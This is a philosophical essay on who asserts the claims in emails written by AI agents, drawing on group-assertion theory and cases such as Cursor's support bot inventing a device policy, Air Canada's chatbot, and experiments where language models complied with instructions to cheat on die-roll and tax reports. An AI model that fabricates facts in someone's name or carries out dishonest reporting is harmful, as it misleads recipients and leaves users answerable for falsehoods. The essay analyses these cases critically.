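The executive who signs without reading supports the first premise. The second premise also looks right. If Ana tells Ben, "Whatever my accountant says about my income is correct," she has vouched for a figure that the accountant may not have calculated yet. A general power of attorney, Ludwig's model for committing oneself in advance, works the same way, since nobody who signs one knows every document it will cover.

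The argument is most likely to fail at its third premise. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) concludes that a chatbot could assert things for a person or organisation only where that person or organisation has adopted an attitude of "blanket endorsement" towards what the chatbot produces. Permission to send email seems to fall well short of that. Ana might have turned off approval months ago because she was tired of clicking, much as people accept cookies on a website. OpenAI's label "Allow all actions" describes what the software may do, and a user could easily choose it without thinking about what she would then be claiming.

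Whether Ana's permission amounts to an endorsement depends on what she knew when she gave it. Suppose she understood that the AI agent would write the emails as well as send them, that they would go out in the first person under her name, and that recipients would take their factual statements to be hers. If she let them go out anyway, it is hard to see what else she would have to do to endorse them. The executive who leaves her assistant in charge doesn't need to announce that she stands by the letters. But if Ana thought that the software would send only drafts she had already seen, she hasn't endorsed anything by turning off approval. The third premise is therefore true of some users and false of others, even when they have chosen the same setting.

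*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes what people call agentic AI as delegated human agency and argues that responsibility stays on the human side, where people set the objective and configure the permissions. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the assertion in Ana's email is hers in particular, because the human side also includes the provider's staff. The best reason for thinking the assertion is hers is that she knew what she was permitting.

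### Can you assert something you have never thought about?

Someone could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. An assertion both presents something as true and makes its author answerable for it. Presenting a claim as true seems to require having that particular claim in mind, and in version 3 Ana may never have thought of the claim that cleaners came on 3 June. People are often answerable for things they didn't do, as when you have to pay for a neighbour's sofa that your dog chewed. Similarly, Ana might be answerable for the email without having asserted anything in it.

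The usual reply is that commitment doesn't require belief or awareness. Liars commit themselves to claims they don't believe, and the executive commits herself to letters she hasn't read. *AI assertion*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can assert things, argues that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. This condition fits the reply, since Ben can hold Ana to account whatever she was thinking when the email went out.

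The reply is correct about commitment, but it doesn't settle whether Ana asserted anything. A person who asserts the axioms of geometry commits herself to Pythagoras's theorem, even if she has never heard of it, but we wouldn't say that she has asserted the theorem. Assertion also requires something that presents the particular claim as true.

The text of a ghostwritten letter does this. Ana's email contains the claim about the cleaning as a declarative sentence above her name, whereas nothing the geometer said contains the theorem. She also arranged for emails like this to go out as her statements, whereas nobody arranges for a dog's behaviour to count as its owner's. So if the third premise holds, both parts of an assertion are present, although the software supplied the wording and Ana supplied the commitment.

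Ana asserts the sentence in an extended sense, much like assertion through a spokesperson in Ludwig's account. The objection is right that she has asserted nothing in the basic sense, in which a person asserts something herself. But we need the extended sense to work out who has to defend, correct or withdraw the sentence.

Ludwig's account of spokespersons would not attribute the sentence about the cleaning to Ana, because it is more specific than anything she intended. When a spokesperson improvises, the audience can attribute the details of the wording to her and the gist to her principal. Ghostwriting gives a different result, because a letter in Ana's first person has no second speaker who could take responsibility for the details. If she has arranged for letters of that kind, she can't claim the general message and attribute the sentences to somebody else.

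### Version 3, version 4 and the missing receipt

Ana asserts the sentence about the cleaning in version 1, where she dictated it, and in version 2, where she read the draft before sending it. In version 3 she asserts it in the extended sense if she understood what she was permitting.

In version 4 the AI agent invented the cleaning, but Ana authorised exactly as much as she did in version 3. An account based only on authorisation therefore gives the same result for both versions. If she asserts the true sentence in version 3, she also asserts the invented one in version 4.

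Attributing the fabrication to Ana is the right result, though it can seem unfair because she neither made it up nor saw it. People make false and groundless assertions all the time, so a sentence can be her assertion even if she has no receipt to support it. Otherwise, she would be committed to the sentence only when she had evidence for it. But we hold people answerable for claims largely to deal with the cases where the claim is bad. An executive whose assistant made up a payment date in a letter has to correct it, and can't tell the customer that the sentence wasn't hers.

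The missing receipt does affect how Ana can respond. If Ben challenges the sentence in version 3, she can find the receipt and show it to him, although she may not have known that the email relied on it. In version 4 she has nothing to show and has to withdraw the claim. She hasn't lied, since she didn't know what the email said and didn't intend to deceive Ben. She may have been careless, and how careless depends on how likely she should have thought the software was to invent something.

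This verdict assumes that Ana gave the same authorisation in both versions. But someone might argue that any sensible instruction implicitly rules out inventing facts, in which case the AI agent exceeded its instructions in version 4.

### When people specify only a goal

A rule that users never assert what they haven't seen would suit people who prefer not to look. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes thirteen experiments, in four main studies, on how people behave when a machine reports something for them.

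In the first study, 597 participants watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so a reported six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants and was the same, except that those in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves. About half of them delegated. The share of honest participants was very similar in both studies:

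| Method | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each result | about 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Example data | One of three sets of reports to train the machine on | about 50% |
| Goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, which may have made the goal group look less honest than a different scale would have. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the pattern. They attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell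 out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave that to the machine.

This is a good reason not to require that people know the exact claim before they can be answerable for it. The participants had seen the dice, so they knew what an honest report would contain. Those who chose "maximize profit" didn't pick the false numbers, but it would be absurd to let them disown the report for that reason.

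Ana's case is less suspicious because "get my deposit back" doesn't openly offer a trade between accuracy and profit, as the dial did. Her instruction is also an ordinary sentence, which makes it closer to those in the third study, where 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for both human and machine agents. Participants classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. That is roughly the level found with explicit rules and far below the level found with the dial. There was also no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. So the experiments don't suggest that most users who state a goal in words are implicitly asking for a lie.

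The models complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. When instructed to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In the fourth study, participants earned money on a sorting task and then had to report their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied roughly 60% of the time on this task. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even when refusing cost them money. A human assistant who objects to a dishonest letter gives the executive a chance to think again, and users who delegate to software may lose that protection.

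All of these results concern reported die rolls and tax reports. None of the participants sent a message to someone like Ben, who could write back and ask which firm had done the cleaning. The prospect of such a question might make people more careful about what they delegate. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case that looks more like version 4. Users of a tool for writing consumer reviews gave it vague guidance, and it produced reviews with specific claims that were false. The sanction was imposed on the tool.

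## When does a company assert what its AI agent writes?

In version 6, the letting company's AI agent writes to Ana, "The inspection found damage costing £240." No employee has seen the message, and perhaps nobody at the company has thought about the damage or its cost. An individual like Ana rarely asserts a sentence she has never considered, but a large company routinely does, because most of its staff have never heard of most of the statements made in its name. Philosophers have therefore already asked how a group can assert something that none of its members asserts or believes, though they had human spokespersons in mind.

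### What Philip Morris asserted about disease X

Lackey thinks groups make assertions in two ways. In *coordinated* group assertion, the members produce a message together, as when stranded tourists spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. In *authority-based* group assertion, which she regards as the core kind, someone with the authority to speak for the group does so. The email about the damage can't be a coordinated assertion, since no employees worked together on it.

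Her main example of the authority-based kind is a spokesperson whom the tobacco company Philip Morris hires from outside. The company tells the spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, somebody asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at Philip Morris has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that it doesn't. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has asserted that smoking doesn't cause disease X, although no member of the company has asserted or believed it.

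She gives three conditions for a spokesperson's statement to be the group's assertion:

1. The spokesperson reasonably intends to convey the information through the content of what she communicates.
2. The information belongs to a domain on which she has the authority to speak for the group.
3. She is acting in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

The word "reasonably" excludes hopeless attempts to communicate, such as winking at the public to tell them the company's name. The condition about domains means that this spokesperson can commit Philip Morris on the safety of smoking but not on the company's finances. The last condition excludes what a spokesperson says off duty. If a spokesman on holiday tells his wife that the company ignored good evidence about the dangers of smoking, he is speaking as a husband, so the company has not asserted it.

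Lackey argues that spokespersons don't assert anything when they speak for a group, against the view that the spokesperson is the one asserting and we credit the company only as a manner of speaking. An asserter ought to have grounds for her claim and has to answer challenges to it, and here both demands fall on the company. Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, adds that a new press officer can retract what her predecessor told reporters. Nobody can retract an assertion that somebody else made, so the assertion must have belonged to the group.

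Lackey also explains why a group can assert things it doesn't believe. A person can authorise a lawyer to speak for her, and even to lie for her, but she can't authorise the lawyer to believe something for her.

### Who intends to tell Ana about the damage?

Most of this applies easily to version 6. The company gave its AI agent the job of writing to tenants about inspections, so the sentence about the damage falls within the right domain. The agent also has no private conversations, such as with a spouse on holiday, and it writes to tenants only as the company's representative.

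The difficulty is finding someone with the required intention. No employee intends to tell Ana that the inspection found damage costing £240. A manager may intend that the agent send tenants accurate messages about inspections, but that isn't an intention to convey this particular claim. In Lackey's example, the spokesperson has the intention that the company lacks. Here only the software could have it, and whether software can intend anything is controversial. Lackey's condition still requires an intention to express something with a communicable content, although Townsend points out that this is a very weak condition, which even someone writing in a private diary satisfies.

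In a footnote, Lackey discusses a very similar case. Three committee members each upload some information to an automated system, which combines it and publishes a report of the committee's view. No member knows the result. Lackey says that, strictly speaking, the committee hasn't asserted it, because nobody intends to convey it. At most it is an assertion "in only an extended sense". In support, she notes that the members could learn something from the report. If the report were the committee's own assertion, the committee would be learning from itself, which she takes to be absurd.

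That argument seems to rule out too much. Lackey herself says that lawyers often speak for clients on legal matters the clients know nothing about. A client might well learn some law from what her lawyer asserts on her behalf in court, and the assertion is still hers. So Lackey's case against the automated report depends entirely on the missing intention.

Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, gives a reason to think that the intention matters less than Lackey supposes, at least for deciding whose assertion it is. Suppose a union authorises a negotiator to accept or reject whatever the employer offers. When she accepts, she is the one who intends to communicate acceptance, and the union's members may not find out until later. Yet the union has accepted the deal and has to keep to it. Paterson concludes that the speaker is whoever is responsible for the speech act in the right way, regardless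 of who had the intention. The union took responsibility in advance by authorising the negotiator. William Alston, whose work Paterson builds on, compares a speaker to the head of a department, who has to answer for work her subordinates did.

The letting company looks a lot like the union, but the negotiator has the relevant intention and the AI agent may not. That difference matters because Paterson claims only that the intention may belong to someone other than the speaker, not that a speech act can occur without it.

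### Smoke that is safe and batteries that explode

Marsili raises a different objection to Lackey's intention condition, that it lets in too much. In his example, a company called Nicotella is about to launch an e-cigarette when it discovers that the battery can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing division to claim only that the smoke is safe. The advertisements make this claim, which is true, but the board wants customers to conclude falsely that the device itself is safe.

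Nicotella has misled its customers, but it never asserted that the device is safe. Under Lackey's conditions, however, it did assert this, because it reasonably intended to convey it through what it stated. Marsili adds that her conditions don't separate assertions from other speech acts. A cosmetics company that prints "We advise customers to use" its shampoo with its conditioner is giving advice, even if it hopes people will infer something false about how well the two work together.

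He also thinks a domain is only one of many possible limits on a spokesperson's authority. A company might let a lawyer speak for it only at weekends, or only if she doesn't contradict its earlier statements. He therefore asks only whether the spokesperson had the authority to make this statement in this context. Companies can restrict AI agents in similar ways, for example by requiring an employee to approve any claim for more than a certain sum.

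Marsili's alternative develops the commitment account. Tollefsen (2019), in *Can Groups Assert That P?*, asks who the actor is when an institution issues a statement. Her condition, as Marsili reports it, is that a group asserts something only if it is committed to its truth. Marsili accepts this but thinks it isn't enough for an assertion, since a group can be committed to things it has merely implied. On his definition, a group makes an assertion through a spokesperson when she does the following with the group's authority:

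- She utters words that have the claim as their explicit content.
- She thereby presents the claim as true.
- She thereby undertakes commitment to it on the group's behalf.

This definition doesn't mention an intention to convey anything. Marsili's separate definition for statements that members make together includes the word "intentionally", but he notes that one can drop it if one thinks groups can assert things without intending to.

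The sentence in Ana's email is a plain declarative, so it presents the damage as a fact. It is harder to say whether software can "undertake" a commitment for a company. People normally undertake commitments knowingly, so a critic could say that Marsili has reintroduced the intention under another name.

Booking confirmations suggest that a company can commit itself through automated messages. An airline's computer sends a passenger the message "Your seat on the 9.40 flight is confirmed." No employee sees it, and the computer surely intends nothing, but the passenger can hold the airline to it. The airline committed itself when it set up a system to send such messages in its name.

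The critic can point out that somebody at the airline wrote the template and decided when it should go out, whereas nobody wrote the sentence about the damage. But a spokesperson who improvises also says things that nobody at the company wrote beforehand. If a company can commit itself through a person who chooses the words, and through a machine that sends messages unsupervised, we need a reason why it can't do so through a machine that does both. The best reason available is that the spokesperson uses judgement and the template follows a rule that a person checked, while the AI agent may have neither safeguard. That matters to how careful the company has been and to whether Ana should believe the message, but it doesn't show that the company has committed itself to less. The company chose to have its tenants receive statements in its name, and the lack of safeguards was part of that choice.

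The letting company also has a weaker case than Ana had for saying that it never endorsed the messages. She may have turned off an approval setting without thinking about the consequences, whereas a company that connects an AI agent to its tenants' inboxes does so to have it tell them things. So on a commitment account, the letting company asserts that the inspection found damage costing £240, in the same extended sense that an informed user asserts an email she hasn't seen. But if assertion requires someone to intend to convey the particular claim, and software can't have such an intention, then nobody has asserted it.

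Marsili requires an assertion to be explicit, which limits what Ana can hold the company to. She will probably infer from the email that the company blames her for the damage. If the damage was there before she moved in, the company has misled her but hasn't asserted anything false.

### One kind of group assertion or two?

Lackey, Ludwig and Marsili all separate what members assert together from what a group asserts through a spokesperson. In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia (2025) rejects this division because it leaves out some assertions by "radically collaborative" research groups and wrongly includes groups that are only proxies for an individual. For example, when a public relations team drafts and issues a statement for a film star, the team coordinates its work and intends to convey the message, but the star is the one asserting. Garibay Garcia proposes that in all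 group assertions, the speakers exercise an authority to assert on behalf of the group.

On this account, the answer in version 6 depends on whether the AI agent can *exercise* authority or only has effects that the company arranged. Someone who thinks only people and groups of people exercise authority could say that the staff who deployed the agent exercised theirs, and that the email was the result. The same reasoning applies to the booking confirmation.

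Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Groups can speak*, extends the account to all group speech acts and argues that if groups can speak without their members speaking, they can also have mental states that their members lack. A group's beliefs may then be held outside its members, so the contents of an inspector's report that nobody in the office has read could be among the letting company's beliefs. If the AI agent took the £240 figure from such a report, the company would be sincere in what it told Ana, even though no employee had an opinion about the damage. Lackey would disagree, because she ties a group's beliefs to those of its members.

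### The spokesperson who guesses

*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) describes a spokesperson who, unlike the one from Philip Morris, doesn't know even her company's general position. At a press conference, a journalist asks her whether the drug company's slow-release opioid pill is still safe if someone crushes the coating. The question falls within her domain, but she doesn't know what the company thinks and has no time to find out, so she makes her best guess and says the pill is safe. Most of the board believe the opposite, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the coating raises the risk of overdose and addiction.

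On Lackey's view, the company has asserted that the crushed pill is safe, because the spokesperson intended to convey this, had authority over the topic and spoke in her role. Lackey also says that an assertion is still the group's when its authorised spokesperson gets the group's position wrong through incompetence or negligence. The spokesperson is the closest human counterpart to an AI agent that has the job of answering customers, lacks the answer and produces something plausible. Unlike the agent, she is trying to match the company's view and knows that she is guessing.

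Something similar happened at Anysphere, which makes the AI programming tool Cursor. In April 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, Cursor's users reported that the software was unexpectedly logging them out. One of them contacted support and got an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email stated that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy. Fortune reported that a bot had written the email and made up the rule. The story spread among programmers, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

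Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then posted on Reddit. NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* quotes him as writing "We have no such policy" and calling the email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He later apologised on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and said the company had refunded the user.

The bot wrote in an email that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription. On Lackey's conditions, Cursor asserted this only if the bot intended to convey it, because no person did. On a commitment account, which is simpler, Cursor asserted it because the company had to answer for the statement, as Truell did. The email stated the rule outright and came from the address where customers go to learn Cursor's rules, and Truell himself described the bot as front-line support.

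His reply isn't conclusive, though. If Townsend is right that only the asserter can retract, then a retraction by Truell would show that the assertion was Cursor's. But he would also have written "We have no such policy" if a fraudster had sent the email in Cursor's name, and then he would have had nothing to retract. The apology and the refund are better evidence that the assertion was Cursor's, since companies don't usually apologise for a stranger's forgery as if it were their own mistake, but they might do so to calm angry customers.

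### Did the company lie?

Cursor's staff presumably knew that the company had no rule about devices. So if Cursor asserted the rule, it asserted something that the relevant staff believed was false. That sounds like a lie, but it was surely just a blunder.

Lackey can explain this because she holds that lying also requires an intention to be deceptive. But Hyska argues that this requirement causes a problem in the opioid case. The board didn't know that the spokesperson was going to make the statement, so on many theories of group intention the company didn't intend to be deceptive. On those theories, the company still wouldn't have lied if an executive had deliberately kept the spokesperson and the board uninformed so that nobody could accuse it of lying. Lackey's project was to stop groups from escaping responsibility in such ways. She could adopt a theory on which a company can have intentions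 that its members lack, but she accepts such theories only for things that one party can authorise another to do for it, and Hyska thinks that clearly nobody can intend something on another's behalf.

Marsili argues that a group can lie without intending to deceive. He imagines a case where there is conclusive proof that Volkswagen's board knew about a device for cheating emissions tests. The company still denies it, purely because a legal loophole protects everyone as long as the company admits nothing. The denial fools nobody and isn't meant to, but it is still a lie. If asserting what the group believes to be false is enough for lying, the opioid company lied too. But so did Cursor, which is a problem for this view.

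Cursor and the scheming executive seem to differ in whether anyone at the company knew that false statements were likely to go out, or deliberately avoided finding out. An AI agent makes it much easier to avoid finding out, because the company can leave the agent's messages unread. A letting company that noticed its agent inventing repair costs, and left it running because tenants usually paid, would be hard to tell apart from a liar, even if no employee saw the email that Ana received.

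### Air Canada and the chatbot that answered for itself

Companies have occasionally tried to pass responsibility to the software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the airline's bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's employees later told him that he couldn't. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

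Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* quotes him calling this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. According to a summary by the law firm Lerners, this included finding that Air Canada had made an untrue or misleading representation "through the chatbot". Mondaq puts the award at $812.02.

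The phrase "through the chatbot" resembles Ludwig's account of spokespersons, but the decision concerned liability, and a company can be liable for things that involve no assertion, such as a wet floor. Paterson calls a party that willingly takes responsibility for a speech act its *major speaker*, and a party that has the responsibility only because somebody else imposed it a *minor speaker*. In court, Air Canada asked not to be treated as a speaker at all. But it had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions, which looks like taking responsibility in advance, and a company can't undo that by objecting later.

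### Does the provider assert anything to Ben?

Cursor and Air Canada each deployed software that wrote to customers in the company's own name. Ana's AI agent writes on her behalf, not on its provider's. But in version 3, Ana never saw the sentence about the cleaning, and the provider had trained or adapted the model that composed it, so one might think that the provider asserted it.

There is some reason to think that the provider asserts what Ana's email says. Its decisions did more to determine the sentence than Ana did by typing four words. Its staff's ignorance of the flat can't settle the matter, because nobody at Philip Morris had heard of disease X either. The provider also profits from a product that it expects to make factual statements to strangers. If the letting company asserts what its AI agent writes because it set up the arrangement, it might seem arbitrary to exempt the provider,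 which set up the larger arrangement that makes Ana's email possible.

Whether a company asserts what its software writes depends on whom the software is authorised to speak for. Philip Morris authorised its spokesperson to speak for Philip Morris about smoking. The provider authorises its software to speak for users, and that doesn't authorise it to speak for the provider about the state of Ben's flat. The email shows Ben Ana's name and address and gives him no reason to think that anyone else is vouching for the cleaning. The provider is more like a public relations team that drafts a statement for a film star. Its employees were working on a product that speaks for someone else, however many of them contributed and however well they coordinated.

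Townsend's point about retraction leads to the same conclusion. If the provider wrote to Ben to withdraw the claim about the cleaning, he would be puzzled, and Ana's claim would still stand until she withdrew it. If his accountant asked how he knew that cleaners had come, he would refer her to Ana, and he might not even know which provider was involved.

The provider doesn't assert what Ana's email says, because the email didn't present it to Ben as a speaker. Its terms of service matter less. If they state that the software can make mistakes and that users are responsible for checking what it writes, that is good evidence that the provider hasn't willingly taken on the commitments in users' emails, and so isn't their major speaker. But Ben has never seen those terms or agreed to them. If the email had presented the provider as vouching for the cleaning, a disclaimer addressed to Ana wouldn't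 have cancelled that, just as Cursor couldn't have disowned its support email by pointing to a contract with its own suppliers.

The provider may still be answerable for something. Paterson notes that parents can be responsible, to a degree, for what their children claim or promise, though the parents aren't the speakers in either of her senses. If the agent invents the cleaning, as in version 4, Ana could fairly complain that the provider sold her a product that makes things up, and Ben might have a complaint too. These complaints would be about a faulty product, and wouldn't oblige the provider to produce a receipt or defend the claim that cleaners came.

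A provider sometimes speaks through its own software. If Ana asks the assistant whether it will show her each email before sending it, and it wrongly tells her that it always will, the provider has used an AI agent to tell a customer about its product. In that exchange it is a deploying company, like Cursor. The provider isn't telling a customer about its product in Ben's email, so if Ana didn't understand what she was permitting, the sentence about the cleaning is either the AI agent's own assertion or nobody's.

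## Does the AI agent itself assert anything?

If Ana didn't understand what she was permitting, only the software that wrote the sentence about the cleaning could have asserted it. If software can't assert anything, then nobody asserted it, even though Ben received a plain statement of fact.

An AI agent could play one of three roles in a message. As an *instrument*, it only carries or produces words, as an answering machine does when it plays Ana's greeting to callers. An instrument needs no mind, and any assertion belongs to whoever used it or set it up. As a *proxy*, the agent helps decide what gets said, but its words commit someone else. If the agent asserts something *in its own voice*, it takes on the commitment itself, as a witness does when she testifies.

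Ludwig holds that a spokesperson has a status role, and that only something that exercises its own agency can have one. He adds that people in some status roles, such as judges and senators, belong to the group that accepts the role, whereas a prisoner of war has his role whether he accepts it or not. A spokesperson is surely more like the judge, since it is hard to speak for someone without accepting that you do. Software that can't act intentionally or accept an arrangement is therefore not a proxy in Ludwig's sense. Its messages might still commit Ana, just as a notary's stamp can make a document official without exercising any agency.

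### Driving directions to Irkutsk

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that some machines are more than instruments. He calls an original source of a message a *speech actant*, a term that applies to people and machines alike. A speech actant meets five conditions:

1. The content and force of the message come from the speech actant's own inferences and use of language.
2. It delivers the message actively.
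3. It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance appropriate in the context, such as relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the relevant evidence, to its own related states and behaviour, and to the truth.
5. The message could be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the norms of assertion.

A thermometer fails because it doesn't combine pieces of information into a new message. Even sophisticated translation software fails, because it passes on messages that other people formulated. A route planner like Google Maps does better. It can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, including a warning about a roundabout at step 110. Perhaps no human had considered that route before, and the engineers couldn't have predicted the directions as easily as a thermometer's designer can predict its reading.

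The fifth condition is the most surprising for a machine to meet. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose account Nickel adapts, thought that a machine which simply prints out its internal state can't be insincere, because if it prints something else it has broken down. Nickel replies with the example of a navigation system whose engineers have taken money from a coffee retailer to guide drivers past its shops. The system misstates the fastest route while working as designed. But in this example the engineers are deceiving the drivers, so a machine can meet the condition without being able to lie.

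Ana's AI agent meets most of these conditions more fully than a route planner does. In version 3, it used a receipt and a four-word instruction to write and send a relevant sentence that nobody had formulated for it. In version 4, it invented the cleaning without evidence, but Nickel requires only that a speech actant *usually* responds to evidence. In version 1, Ana dictated the sentence and the agent contributed nothing to the content, so it was only an instrument. The same program can therefore be a speech actant in one email and not in another.

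It remains doubtful whether the force of the message, its being put forward as true, comes from the software. Nickel allows that the machine can supply the content and form while the force comes from whoever is ultimately responsible. In his example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak competently in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why they bought whole wheat flour should ask Bart.

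Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. In his view, responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all", and law and convention help to determine which. He also saw that a principal might exploit this uncertainty. If an airline's automated ticket seller failed to apply a recent price rise, the airline might claim that the sales didn't reflect its intentions and so didn't bind it. Air Canada later tried something similar with its chatbot.

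Nickel's account therefore explains how Ana's AI agent could be the author of the email, but not whether anyone is committed to what the email says. If Ana never understood what she was permitting, and no law or convention assigns what the email says to her, Nickel would say that nobody asserted it.

### A speeding fine from a machine

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) find Nickel's account too vague about whether machines really perform speech acts. Nickel says machines meet his conditions "to a substantial degree", but it is hard to see how someone could promise or assert something to a degree. Green and Michel try to show that a machine can perform a speech act outright, as a proxy.

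Green and Michel begin with signalling, which is less demanding than assertion. A tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is toxic, although the frog doesn't intend to tell anyone. A machine that produces sentences in order to convey the information in them is also signalling. H. P. Grice influentially held that a speaker who means something also intends to affect her audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Green and Michel replace intentions with *objectives*, which represent how the world is to be changed. Unlike some intentions, objectives needn't involve consciousness, and one can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it.

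They also argue that a proxy doesn't need Grice's complicated aim of having the audience recognise its intention. An official might write to a taxpayer in Missouri that she paid $1,234, owed $1,432 and must now pay the remaining $198. Even if he doesn't care whether she reflects on his intentions, his letter contains assertions, a request and a warning, because the state has authorised him to write it and its tax law already commits the state to demanding the money.

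Green and Michel then imagine two machines doing this kind of work. The first, Traffic I, is connected to roadside cameras. It sends a driver a letter stating that he was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit was 80 and owes the municipality of Uckermark 50 euros. The letter ends with a note that it is automatic and valid without a signature. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has goals, as a supermarket's self-service till does, but no objectives.

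The second machine, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder. It measures speeds, consults ten years of traffic statistics, and tells a nearby RobotCop to stop a speeding driver. That RobotCop can question the driver about his reasons and then choose a penalty, from a warning to a fine of 20 euros. Green and Michel argue as follows:

1. Some machines signal in words as proxies for a principal, and what they signal falls within the scope of the principal's commitments.
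2. When a machine does this, it performs a speech act. It has objectives about communicating, but not the further aim that its audience recognise them.
3. Therefore, some machines perform speech acts.

The "machines" in the argument include any that are technologically possible. Green and Michel weren't aware of any that anyone had built.

Green and Michel use Traffic I to support the first premise and RobotCop to support the second. But if Traffic I fits the description in the first premise, the second premise implies that it performs speech acts and has objectives, which they deny. They could avoid this problem by restricting both premises to machines with objectives and relying on RobotCop throughout. The argument would then cover Ana's AI agent only if the agent has objectives.

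Ana's agent would also have to keep within her commitments. Missouri's tax law had already committed the state to demanding the $198 when the official wrote his letter, but Ana hadn't committed herself to anything about 3 June. The letting company in version 6 is more like Missouri. If its rules require it to charge tenants for damage, and an inspector has priced the damage at £240, its AI agent is putting an existing commitment into words. Ana's agent is making a new claim, so Green and Michel's argument doesn't show that it speaks for her unless her permission committed her in advance.

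### Do present AI agents have beliefs and objectives?

Green and Michel illustrate their conditions for beliefs with a marble in a bowl. A machine believes that the marble is in the bowl if it has a representation with that content and treats it as matching the world. The machine must also be complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice, and able to infer that the marble isn't in the cup. The conditions for having an objective are similar, except that the machine treats what it represents as something to bring about, as in "Put the marble in the bowl." They think we can justifiably attribute such states to a machine if the best explanation of its behaviour requires them.

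Ana's AI agent can process sentences about her flat and infer from them, for example, that a receipt for a professional clean is evidence against a claim that nobody cleaned. If a search for "cleaning" finds nothing, it may try the name of a firm. This persistence isn't enough to show that the agent is looking for proof, though that is a natural explanation. A heat-seeking missile also adjusts its course until it hits something, and Green and Michel say that the missile has only a goal.

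It is harder to tell whether the software treats a sentence as true or just as likely text. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne review some relevant experiments in *Chatting with Bots*. Marks and Tegmark studied two models from the LLaMA family and found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true, and vice versa. Todd and colleagues found internal states that seem to represent tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish. By changing these states, they could start or interrupt a task.

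Williams and Bayne conclude that language models probably have states somewhat like beliefs, and may have states that serve some of the functions of intentions. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models on statements and short tasks, which are very different from handling someone's correspondence. Other researchers have also urged caution about inferring beliefs from such results.

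Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against the view that language models have minds. The first is that their humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. The second is that other causes explain their behaviour, so there is no need to attribute mental states to them. The paper finds both arguments powerful but neither decisive.

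Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's outputs would need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that a model can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, an AI agent can't assert anything, because its sentences have no literal meaning. Ana could presumably still adopt its sentence, just as she could sign a sentence spelled out by chance in spilled Scrabble tiles.

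Green and Michel's conditions are less demanding, since they don't require consciousness and allow a system to have beliefs without feelings. By that standard, an AI agent that searches a mailbox, weighs what it finds and answers objections could plausibly have beliefs and objectives, at least about the task in hand. But this would only qualify it to be a proxy, and a proxy's words commit its principal, so the claim about the cleaning wouldn't be the agent's own.

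### If it is a proxy, whose?

The first of Williams and Bayne's two objections to treating chatbots as proxies is that a chatbot usually has no obvious principal. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of Chad, it is unclear on whose behalf the software answers, because nobody wrote or approved the sentence. They accept that the police department that deploys RobotCop is a better candidate for a principal, but this limits the proxy view to cases of blanket endorsement.

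That limitation matters less for emails from AI agents, because they go out on behalf of someone in particular. Ana is the principal for the email to Ben, and the letting company is the principal for the one about the damage. The objection applies again only when the principal hasn't endorsed what the software sends. Then we can say whom the software is *meant* to speak for, but not that it has done so.

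The second objection comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who think people use "proxy assertion" for two different things. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit. Someone with the freedom to interpret her principal's position makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. If a chatbot is a conduit, the proxy view leaves out how much the chatbot contributes to the conversation. If it is an interpreter, it needs the same mental capacities as any other asserter, so the proxy view doesn't avoid that requirement.

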